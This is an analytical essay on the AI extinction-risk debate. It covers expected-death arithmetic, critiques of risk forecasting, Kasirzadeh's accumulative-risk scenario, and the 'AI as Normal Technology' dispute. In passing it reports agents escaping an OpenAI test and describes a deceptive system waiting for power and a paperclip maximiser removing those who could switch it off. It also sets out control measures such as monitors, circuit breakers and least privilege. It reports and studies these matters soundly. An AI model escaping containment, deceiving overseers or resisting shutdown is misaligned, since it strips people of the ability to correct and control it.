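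Narayanan once shared the worry about policy, but he now thinks events have not supported it. He said that since Biden's order the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. A politician who already distrusts AI companies for one reason may be more open to other reasons. Narayanan's account is the impression of someone who follows policy closely, which is weaker evidence than a count of cases would be.

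The claim that talk of extinction takes legislators' time away from present harms therefore remains untested. The laws that passed can't settle it, because a legislature may debate a subject for months and pass nothing. Researchers would need to go through transcripts of hearings, debates and written questions from several countries and record how much of each dealt with extinction, with present harms, and with technology policy in general. If the claim is right, the share of discussion about present harms should fall in the weeks after talk of extinction surges, and fall further than the share about data privacy or online safety. Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 gives such a study a precise starting date.

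## How do people who fear extinction answer the critics?

People who fear extinction argue that the risk may deserve legislators' time even if discussing it takes time away from wrongful arrests or faulty medical software. They give four main reasons: the possible loss is enormous, safeguards take years to build, the same corporate habits cause present and future harms, and better AI will make many present harms worse. A reader can accept any of these reasons without accepting the others.

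### A small chance of an enormous loss

The best-known version of the argument from stakes is in Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He assumed that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if civilisation survives. On that assumption, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives.

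The argument also works if we count only the 8 billion or so people alive today, which matters because many readers distrust a sum in which people who may never exist count for more than people who do. Multiplying the number of people alive by the chance of extinction gives *expected deaths*, the average over all possible outcomes. For example, a 1 percent chance means 80 million expected deaths, about the toll of the Second World War, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000, roughly the number killed on the world's roads in two and a half days.

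The table applies the same calculation to estimates from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, on AI as Normal Technology. The last two columns show how many lives a policy would save on average if it removed a tenth or a thousandth of the risk.

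| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Saved by removing a tenth | Saved by removing a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (AI experts, 75th percentile) | 960 million | 96 million | 960,000 |
| 3% (AI experts, median) | 240 million | 24 million | 240,000 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, median) | 30 million | 3 million | 30,000 |
| One in a million (hypothetical) | 8,000 | 800 | 8 |

The policy may also fail. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 percent, and a treaty limiting AI research has a 30 percent chance of removing a tenth of that risk. On average, the treaty saves 2.4 million lives. But it might backfire, perhaps by driving research into secret military laboratories. If there is also a 20 percent chance that it raises the risk by a tenth, the average saving falls to 800,000 lives. If the chance of helping is instead 20 percent and the chance of backfiring 30 percent, the treaty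 causes an average of 800,000 additional deaths.

Nobody can measure whether the right figures are 30 and 20 or 20 and 30. The huge number of lives at stake doesn't help settle this, because it increases the harm of a wrong choice as much as the benefit of a right one. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, objects to the argument on different grounds. In an interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she points out that AI systems already threaten low-wage workers, disabled people and others with little power. She says that if we wait for a threat that also includes the most privileged person in the world, we imply that the other threats didn't matter until then. This is a good objection to waiting, but the argument from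 stakes doesn't require anyone to wait, and extinction would also kill the people Whittaker worries about. Her objection applies when money or time is short and someone has to choose between threats, which is also when the probability of extinction matters most.

### Can anyone estimate the chance?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these probabilities. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and that all three fail here.

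An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a *reference class*. Extinction caused by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help them work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, researchers have assumed that a machine needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is a guess, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the machine.

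Estimates of extinction risk rest on judgement, and judgements vary enormously. In the tournament, a high estimate among the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low one among the superforecasters. The participants' written reasons included the possibility that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that even the best forecasting record is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. Two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, and so treats a one-in-a-million event as a one-in-a-hundred event. They differ on only about 1 percent of events, and by at most one percentage point on each. Under the *logarithmic score*,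 which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, F's average advantage is on the order of 0.01², or one in ten thousand. Distinguishing an advantage that small from chance takes about 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, predictions. Under the *Brier score*, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

The example seriously undermines attempts to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but it has less force against Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent. A forecaster who keeps giving 10 percent to things that almost never happen will look bad after a hundred or so predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on the missing reference class to answer Hubinger, since skill at predicting elections may not carry over to superintelligence.

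They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up. It imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to name a number near the top of her range.

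The replies vary in quality. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and needs no series of past cases. But the two accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and object only that these estimates of extinction risk lack support. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let us track who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about AI progress, and are happy to forecast test scores or economic effects, where a record can build up.

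Aryeh Englander, who works on models of AI risk, made a better point in a comment on the essay in the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asks that the policies also help if the risk is high.

A legislator who declines to put a number on the risk of extinction still has to bet on it. Suppose a rule does as much harm as 1,000 deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines, and cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth. Counting only people alive today, the rule is worth having if the chance of extinction is above one in 800,000. Anyone who votes against it is betting that the chance is lower or that the rule won't work as promised. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt that such rules would work, and they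 could say so without calling the probabilities meaningless.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent, but warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. For example, someone might think a 10 percent risk and a 0.001 percent risk equally plausible. The ordinary average of the two is about 5 percent, which gives 400 million expected deaths. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is 0.1 percent, which gives 8 million. The ordinary average is the correct one for expected deaths, but it depends almost entirely on the higher guess.

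Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked what the probability of extinction refers to. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable because customers want that, so it is hard to say what "no effort at safety" would mean.

Philip Ball would rather not argue about the numbers. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that the real counter-argument concerns how the industry frames the debate. But even with a better framing, a legislator would still have to decide how to vote on the treaty.

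### Building safeguards before the danger

In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek compared AI in the Independent to a superior alien civilisation that says it will arrive in a few decades. They thought nobody would just tell the aliens to call when they got here, yet humanity was treating AI more or less that way. Ten years later, Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made a similar argument in Science. They wrote that the world took decades to confront climate change, and that with AI, decades could be too long.

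Narayanan and Kapoor also use aliens, but to make the opposite point. If they predicted an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. But they concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of existential risk, it may be too late.

An essay on Common Dreams suggests that the AI companies' own plans are a warning that superintelligence may be coming. The companies are organising immense sums of money around it, so the public can't call it science fiction "while the industry treats superintelligence as a business plan". But a business plan doesn't prove that the thing will work. Mark Zuckerberg had one for the metaverse, which failed. Newport, who is sceptical about superintelligence, would reject this warning.

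Even if Newport is right, he has answered only half of the argument, because how early we need to start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long the safeguards take. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. If an agreement on AI took as long, a government that expected superintelligence in 2045 would already be late. But people who design safeguards too early may design the wrong ones. Amodei rejected the 2023 pause for much the same reason.

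### Shared causes

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who takes the risk of extinction seriously, wrote a cover story on AI for the socialist magazine Jacobin in 2024. In a LessWrong post about it, *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, he said that the bitter argument between people who fear extinction and people who study existing harms hides a more meaningful divide between those who want to make AI more profitable and those who want to make it more human. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he argued that managing existential risks will mean taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry.

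Gebru could agree with much of that. According to Fakti.bg, she thinks hypothetical scenarios obscure problems such as opaque decisions and the concentration of power in a few companies. A lack of outside checks is also common to cases as different as the Dutch risk model, Epic's sepsis alarm and the OpenAI test from which the agents escaped.

Sanders has tried to build a coalition on this basis. According to Common Dreams, he spoke at a symposium in April 2026 about threatened jobs, lonely young people who confide in chatbots, mass surveillance and fabricated information before turning to the danger he ranks highest, loss of control over machines smarter than people. The critics weren't won over. Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to the event and called it part of his "descent into doomerism". They think an ally who warns of superintelligence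 helps spread the companies' story, however good his other policies are.

Another, more practical difficulty is that two harms can have the same cause and still need different remedies. An evaluator who checks whether a model can help build a biological weapon won't discover that a benefits office is singling out foreigners. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. Opening companies to outside inspection would serve both camps, but somebody would still have to decide what the inspectors look for.

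### Does better AI make present harms worse?

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued in his book *Geek Heresy* that technology amplifies what people already intend and are able to do. In the WEMU interview *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity* (2026), he ranked AI disasters by the number of zeros in the count of people affected. He guessed that AI could already cause a level four or five disaster, harming tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and that a level nine disaster, harming billions, could be years or even months away. His examples were attacks on power grids, water supplies and air traffic control. He said that after a week without electricity, patients who depend on medical devices would die and sanitation would collapse.

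Critics reply that a machine that isn't capable can still do damage if people believe it is. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, blames exaggerated claims for encouraging the use of AI in war and health care before it is ready. Such claims also make people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes.

Both accounts are right, but about different harms. Better software should reduce harms caused by error. A more accurate face-recognition system might have spared Robert Williams his arrest, and a smaller share of alarms are false with Epic's second sepsis model than with its first. But better software increases the harm when it comes from the software doing what its user wants. More convincing deepfakes hurt more people, and police who arrest fewer innocent people because their face-recognition system is accurate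 can also use it to identify everyone at a demonstration. Greater accuracy may also reduce the harm from errors less than expected because, as Marcetic points out, people check a reliable machine less often and may miss the errors that remain.

### The quarrel on the left in September 2026

Coxon's resignation brought these arguments together within a few weeks, and much of the dispute was between people who agree about corporate power. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo*, Gebru argued that OpenAI uses advanced mathematics to impress ordinary people and spread a false story about superintelligence, and that politicians then act on press releases without consulting mathematicians. She complained that the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Bernie Sanders keeps shrinking, and that hurried laws are badly written.

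Sanders was hardly reacting to a press release when he proposed a ban on superintelligence, because his symposium had taken place five months earlier. The timing may seem to support Gebru, since Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that he announced the ban on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its model Astra. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs a computer can verify, as The Next Web reported. Checking them would not settle much, because Gebru could accept every proof and still deny that the model is on its way to superintelligence. Her other complaint, that companies hurrying towards stock-market listings forget their ethics, is close to what Coxon said.

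Leigh Phillips replied to dismissive critics on the left in Jacobin on 17 September, the day after the same magazine published Seymour's attack on "doomsaying". He granted that their suspicion was reasonable, since Silicon Valley had already oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier prophecies of doom, from overpopulation to black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, had not come true. But he argued that, as in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the threat can still be real after false alarms, which make people slower to respond to it. Each alarm therefore needs its own examination.

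He lists the Y2K bug among the false alarms, but companies and governments had spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars repairing their software before 2000. People still dispute how much damage the repairs prevented. A danger that people prepare for well can look afterwards like one that never existed, so the absence of a disaster doesn't prove that the warning was wrong.

Phillips also cites sources with no financial stake in AI. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned about AI's threat to banking systems, and Britain's AI Security Institute studies cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Their concerns are good evidence that advanced AI is dangerous but much weaker evidence that it could cause extinction, and Phillips says readers needn't find extinction especially plausible to accept his case. His remedy would suit many of the critics because he wants organised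 labour and state regulation to "form a pincer movement" against the real dangers.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* goes further and accuses the left of ignoring a technology it dislikes. It quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", as an example of people who think the question of what AI can do is closed. The accusation is unfair to Gebru and Bender, who have studied language models for years. It better fits people who repeat the pair's 2021 phrase as though it settled what a model can do in 2026.

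Nathan Robinson, a left-wing magazine publisher whom Phillips quotes, asked how AI would cause extinction. Yudkowsky usually answers that an amateur playing chess against the best program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. The amateur can be sure because the program has already beaten countless people, but nobody has watched a superintelligence compete against humanity. Yudkowsky's argument also has to show that everyone would die, not just that humanity would lose. Toyama, who calls an AI doomsday "definitely possible", doubts that killing literally everybody would be easy.

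### Collapse by accumulation

In 2023 Hinton told CNN that his worries were different from Gebru's, and that hers were not as "existentially serious". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, challenges this separation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which describes two ways AI might end civilisation.

A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt existential catastrophe, such as a superintelligence taking over. In Bostrom's example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips acquires more and more resources and removes the people who might switch it off. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller disruptions and doesn't require a superintelligence. Each disruption weakens society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

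Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulation with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible, and household gadgets give attackers a way into networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any news source riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

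She borrows her method from *systems analysis*, the study of how effects spread between connected parts. In the decisive case, one machine reaches nearly every part of the system and grows stronger at each step. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb a few parts, and the disturbances reinforce one another. An economic shock, for example, can deepen political distrust, which makes the economy harder to repair.

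Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic is evidence that a shock can spread everywhere quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. She also considers the complaint that accumulation is too complicated to predict, and replies that the complexity is an advantage because it encourages detailed monitoring. That seems optimistic, because she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, and without them the people monitoring wouldn't know when to raise the alarm.

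The Dutch benefits scandal is a small test of the accumulative hypothesis. It brought down a cabinet and disrupted legitimate checks on benefits, so one harm led to others. But the courts, the data protection authority and parliament kept working, and the state began to compensate the victims. To support the hypothesis, researchers would need to find that AI causes such harms faster than institutions can repair them.

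The distinction partly reconciles the two sides. It gives people who fear collapse a reason to care about surveillance and fraud, and it gives critics a way to discuss existential risk without believing in superintelligent machines. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies watch for trouble in each sector and share what they find, with central, international control over the most advanced AI. Gebru could support the sector monitoring. International control would resemble the control of nuclear weapons, and people will want it only if they think somebody might build a machine that dangerous.

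The scenario also depends on software that can black out three continents, so the old disagreement about what AI can do applies here too. Whittaker could reasonably object that a wrongful arrest matters whether or not it helps to bring down civilisation. Yudkowsky would object that a society could fix every present harm on Kasirzadeh's list and still die when someone switches on a superintelligence.

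## Why do some researchers expect AI to change society slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, because putting it to use depends mostly on people and organisations, which change slowly. A company can release a better model in a day, but a hospital that wants to benefit from it still has to find a product that works, train its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. So a sudden jump in AI's abilities needn't cause a sudden jump in unemployment, wealth or danger.

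Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay describes current AI, predicts its foreseeable future and prescribes how to treat it. The prescription, which favours making society resilient over limiting who may build powerful models, makes sense only if the description and the prediction are roughly right. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not assign probabilities to it.

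Two weeks earlier, Kokotajlo and other forecasters had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years. Many readers saw the two texts as opposite ends of a scale. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the forecasters' detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their stages from the theory of how innovations spread. *Invention* produces new methods, *innovation* turns them into products, and *diffusion* is the social process by which more and more people adopt them. In an example from a review in the law journal Jotwell, building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting many law firms to use that tool is diffusion.

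In talks, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of organisations, laws and customs. The table is based on his slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example in software | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
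| Products | Code editors with built-in AI | Experiments comparing work with and without the tool | Unreliability; the last details of a usable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

These researchers expect AI to change society slowly even if new methods arrive quickly. They do suspect that AI researchers follow fashion, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

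Turning a method into a product takes longer when mistakes are costly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because developers couldn't let cars learn through repeated crashes. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also never written down, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry, or even each firm.

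Once a product exists, people need time to learn when it helps them. In their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish deployment, which makes a tool available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it for something that matters. They admit that AI feels faster than earlier technologies. They think this is because a new chatbot feature reaches everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use it, even if they mostly decide not to. In the 1990s, by contrast, a family might have waited years for the price of a computer to fall and tried the internet at a friend's house in the meantime.

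"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adaptation is the slowest stage, and its main evidence is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who simply replaced the steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came after they used electricity's ability to power machines anywhere to rearrange whole factories around the production line. They also had to train and hire workers differently. The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to show up after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

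David also pointed out that part of that delay came from owners not wanting to scrap buildings and machinery that still worked. A law firm that wants to use a language model has much less to scrap. The comparison is therefore good evidence that reorganisation matters, but weaker evidence that it will take 40 years again.

### The bottleneck in numbers

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the job now takes 28 hours. It's about 3.6 times faster, not ten. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

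speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (share unchanged + share accelerated ÷ how many times faster it gets)

| Share of the job that AI accelerates | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI can speed up 80 percent of a 100-hour job, even an infinitely fast AI makes the whole job only five times faster, because the other 20 hours of work remain. After a certain point, speeding up the AI's part further hardly shortens the job.

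The row for one third matches Narayanan's rough estimate for software engineering. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2026) compares knowledge work to a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding means finding out what customers need and whether a problem is worth solving. Executing means writing and fixing the code. Delivering means checking the code, fitting it into the customer's systems, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. Narayanan told Persuasion that each layer makes up about a third of the work, and that AI compresses only the middle one.

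He also thinks the outer layers have grown to fill the time saved. If deciding and delivering took 20 percent longer because there was more code to check, even instant coding would make the job only 1.25 times faster, not 1.5. In fields such as law, competition can eliminate the gain altogether. When both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents faster, they may write more of them without ending the case any sooner.

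Faster work doesn't always mean fewer workers. A team that works 3.6 times faster could produce the same software with 28 percent of its staff, but if cheaper software led customers to want 3.6 times as much, the team would keep everyone. Narayanan's example is the cash machine, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. The number of American tellers grew for decades but has fallen since about 2010 as customers moved to banking by phone.

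### Why test scores mislead

Passing an exam doesn't show that a model can do the job. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but as Narayanan wrote in his slides, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." The exam mainly tests legal knowledge, which language models retrieve well, and gives little weight to the practical skills that are hard to test on a computer.

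*Construct validity* is the technical term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests consistently favour work that is easy to mark, such as sorting legal requests by area of law, which has clear right answers. Good lawyers disagree about the strategy behind a court filing, so test designers tend to avoid such work, although automating it would change the profession far more. Forecasts can have the same flaw. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in maths, physics and computer science.

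An average score can also hide how a system fails. One agent that scores 70 percent might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, while another might fail at random three times in ten on any task. A firm could give the first agent the tasks it can do, but somebody would have to check everything the second one did. In the July 2026 keynote that AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases, and that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

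Testers can narrow the gap by using longer and messier tasks. Narayanan's own group has had agents build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store. As tests become more like paid work, high scores become harder to dismiss as mere skill at taking tests.

### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people have gained it mostly through knowledge and tools. Our bodies and brains barely differ from those of our distant ancestors, who could not split atoms or alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the single scale of intelligence on which warnings about superintelligence often place a mouse, a human and a future machine.

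Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but in their view a capable system endangers people only if it also acquires power. Many researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could withhold power from it, so they work on *alignment*, making a system pursue what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into limiting the power AI systems have.

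They list many ways to control AI without a person approving every step. Auditors can test a system before its release, and monitors can alert people when it behaves oddly. A circuit breaker can halt it when it crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges halt trading after sudden falls. Under the principle of *least privilege*, engineers give a program access only to what its task requires. Designers can make its actions reversible, and a simpler, more reliable AI can watch over a more capable one. The authors predict that specifying and supervising the work of machines will make up a growing share of people's jobs.

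In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". After the attack on Hugging Face, that looks too optimistic. OpenAI knows as much as anyone about containing agents, and its agents still escaped. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that known methods would have worked if the company had applied them well, but if OpenAI's experts misapplied those methods, they are harder to use than they seem.

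The AI Futures Project objects to relying on control. It agrees that control is valuable while AI remains close to human level, but compares using it against far more capable AI to protecting yourself from the Mossad with a good password. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security, yet they still check whether their employees are loyal, which is roughly what alignment means for AI.

They also defend the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a scale. They accept that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but argue that he was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. They see no reason to assume that the best human performance is the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the human limit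 isn't fixed, because people also get better by using AI.

People who use AI do become more capable as it improves, but if every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in its users, AI can at most match them. A more useful test is whether a person with an AI still does better than the AI alone. In chess, such teams once beat the best programs, but now the person adds almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but think most work is different.

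### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to prevent many accidents because unsafe products lose money, and they want regulators to deal with the rest. Competition can push companies to cut corners, as it did in steamboats, meatpacking and mining, but this pressure eased once regulation made firms pay for the harm they caused. Their most recent example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

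The harms of social media are harder to trace than those of driving. When a car hits someone, people can usually tell what went wrong, but researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to teenagers. The paper concedes that some uses of AI will resemble social media more than driving. This exception is important because market pressure discourages only harms that people can trace.

These researchers don't expect countries to race to adopt civilian AI recklessly, because accidents would mostly hurt the country that caused them. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, which the AI Futures Project considers a major omission. The American military buys its most advanced AI from the same companies that sell chatbots, so the government may hesitate to restrain those companies if it fears falling behind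 China.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent it by training models to refuse, because a model often lacks the context. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be writing an advertisement or a message meant to steal passwords. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training stop such messages whoever wrote them. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

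*AI as Normal Technology* defines misalignment as an AI acting against the intentions of its developer or user although nobody meant harm. The paper argues that a machine that took instructions dangerously literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with much. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get to run a paperclip factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but the paper calls this an engineering problem and says that AI will also make deception easier to detect.

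The AI Futures Project answered with the case of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. In July 2025 an update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", and after a short suspension millions of people went back to asking it questions. The company had skipped the kind of early test that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and its customers hardly minded. The case shows that caution isn't automatic, but not that anyone would be so careless with an AI that controlled a power grid.

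Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements soon ruled it out. Measurements couldn't settle the risk of nuclear war in the same way. The forecasters reply that the distinction is much less clear than that, and that people used similar reasoning in early March 2020 to dismiss a pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. The asteroid example also doesn't support ignoring such risks, since astronomers took the 2 percent chance seriously enough to keep measuring.

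### What "normal" means

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable, though some readers had taken it to mean that nothing much would happen. They expect AI, like cars and social media, to change society in ways nobody could work out from the technology alone. They called Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast "eerily accurate" about the technology, but it was mostly wrong about the social effects, as he later conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that governments should prepare to react to surprises instead of relying on prediction.

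The authors also disagreed with some of their new supporters. Interest in the essay rose after the disappointment over GPT-5, but they had never predicted that progress would stall. They expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly, so a weak or strong new model shouldn't change anyone's mind about the thesis. This position is consistent, but it means that evidence about how firms and workers use AI could count against it, while the model news most people follow could not.

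The word "normal" in "AI as Normal Technology" still bothers people who accept much of the argument. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan for Persuasion, agreed that the transformation would take decades but said that something on the scale of electricity "still feels, in some senses, pretty abnormal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objected that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it wouldn't have signalled their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

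### What if AI does the rest of the job?

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the wrong users. Hospitals and courts adopt new software cautiously, but the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads. A doctor can consult ChatGPT about a treatment plan without asking the hospital's permission, much as she might consult a colleague. On this view, language models spread easily because they fit into work people already do.

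Narayanan and Kapoor answer that doctors' use of AI is shallower than it sounds. In one survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Doctors who ask AI for a second opinion are still responsible for the decision. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison, a doctor with a chatbot is like the factory owner who replaced one engine with another without reorganizing the factory.

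The forecasters' larger point is that the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves. These companies face little regulation, know the technology and can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. The AI Futures Project expects that sometime in the next 2 to 10 years, AI will do enough of the companies' research to start a loop of recursive self-improvement. The resulting systems could then help clear the other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. The forecasters also don't accept that learning from experience must take decades. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken so long only because earlier AI needed so much data.

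They expect the unchanged 20 percent in the bottleneck calculation to shrink until it disappears. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, presents this as a simple proof, which assumes that AI can do everything better than people and that whoever does a job best ends up doing it. AI will then also take any new jobs that automation creates, including managing other AIs, and any jobs created after that.

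The proof is valid, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that greater capability alone won't be enough to automate the outer layers of the sandwich, partly because customers want somebody to answer for failures. But a firm can accept legal liability for work that no employee did, as the owner of an automatic car wash does. Mounk suggested that new companies could also get round the obstacle by organising themselves around AI from the start, since they have no old habits to change.

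Narayanan's answer in his AI as Normal Technology keynote is partly moral. He said that a world in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, would already be dystopian, whether or not the AI was aligned. He wants politics to prevent it and admits that this will be hard. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes his prediction depend partly on political action, which competitors who save money by removing people will oppose.

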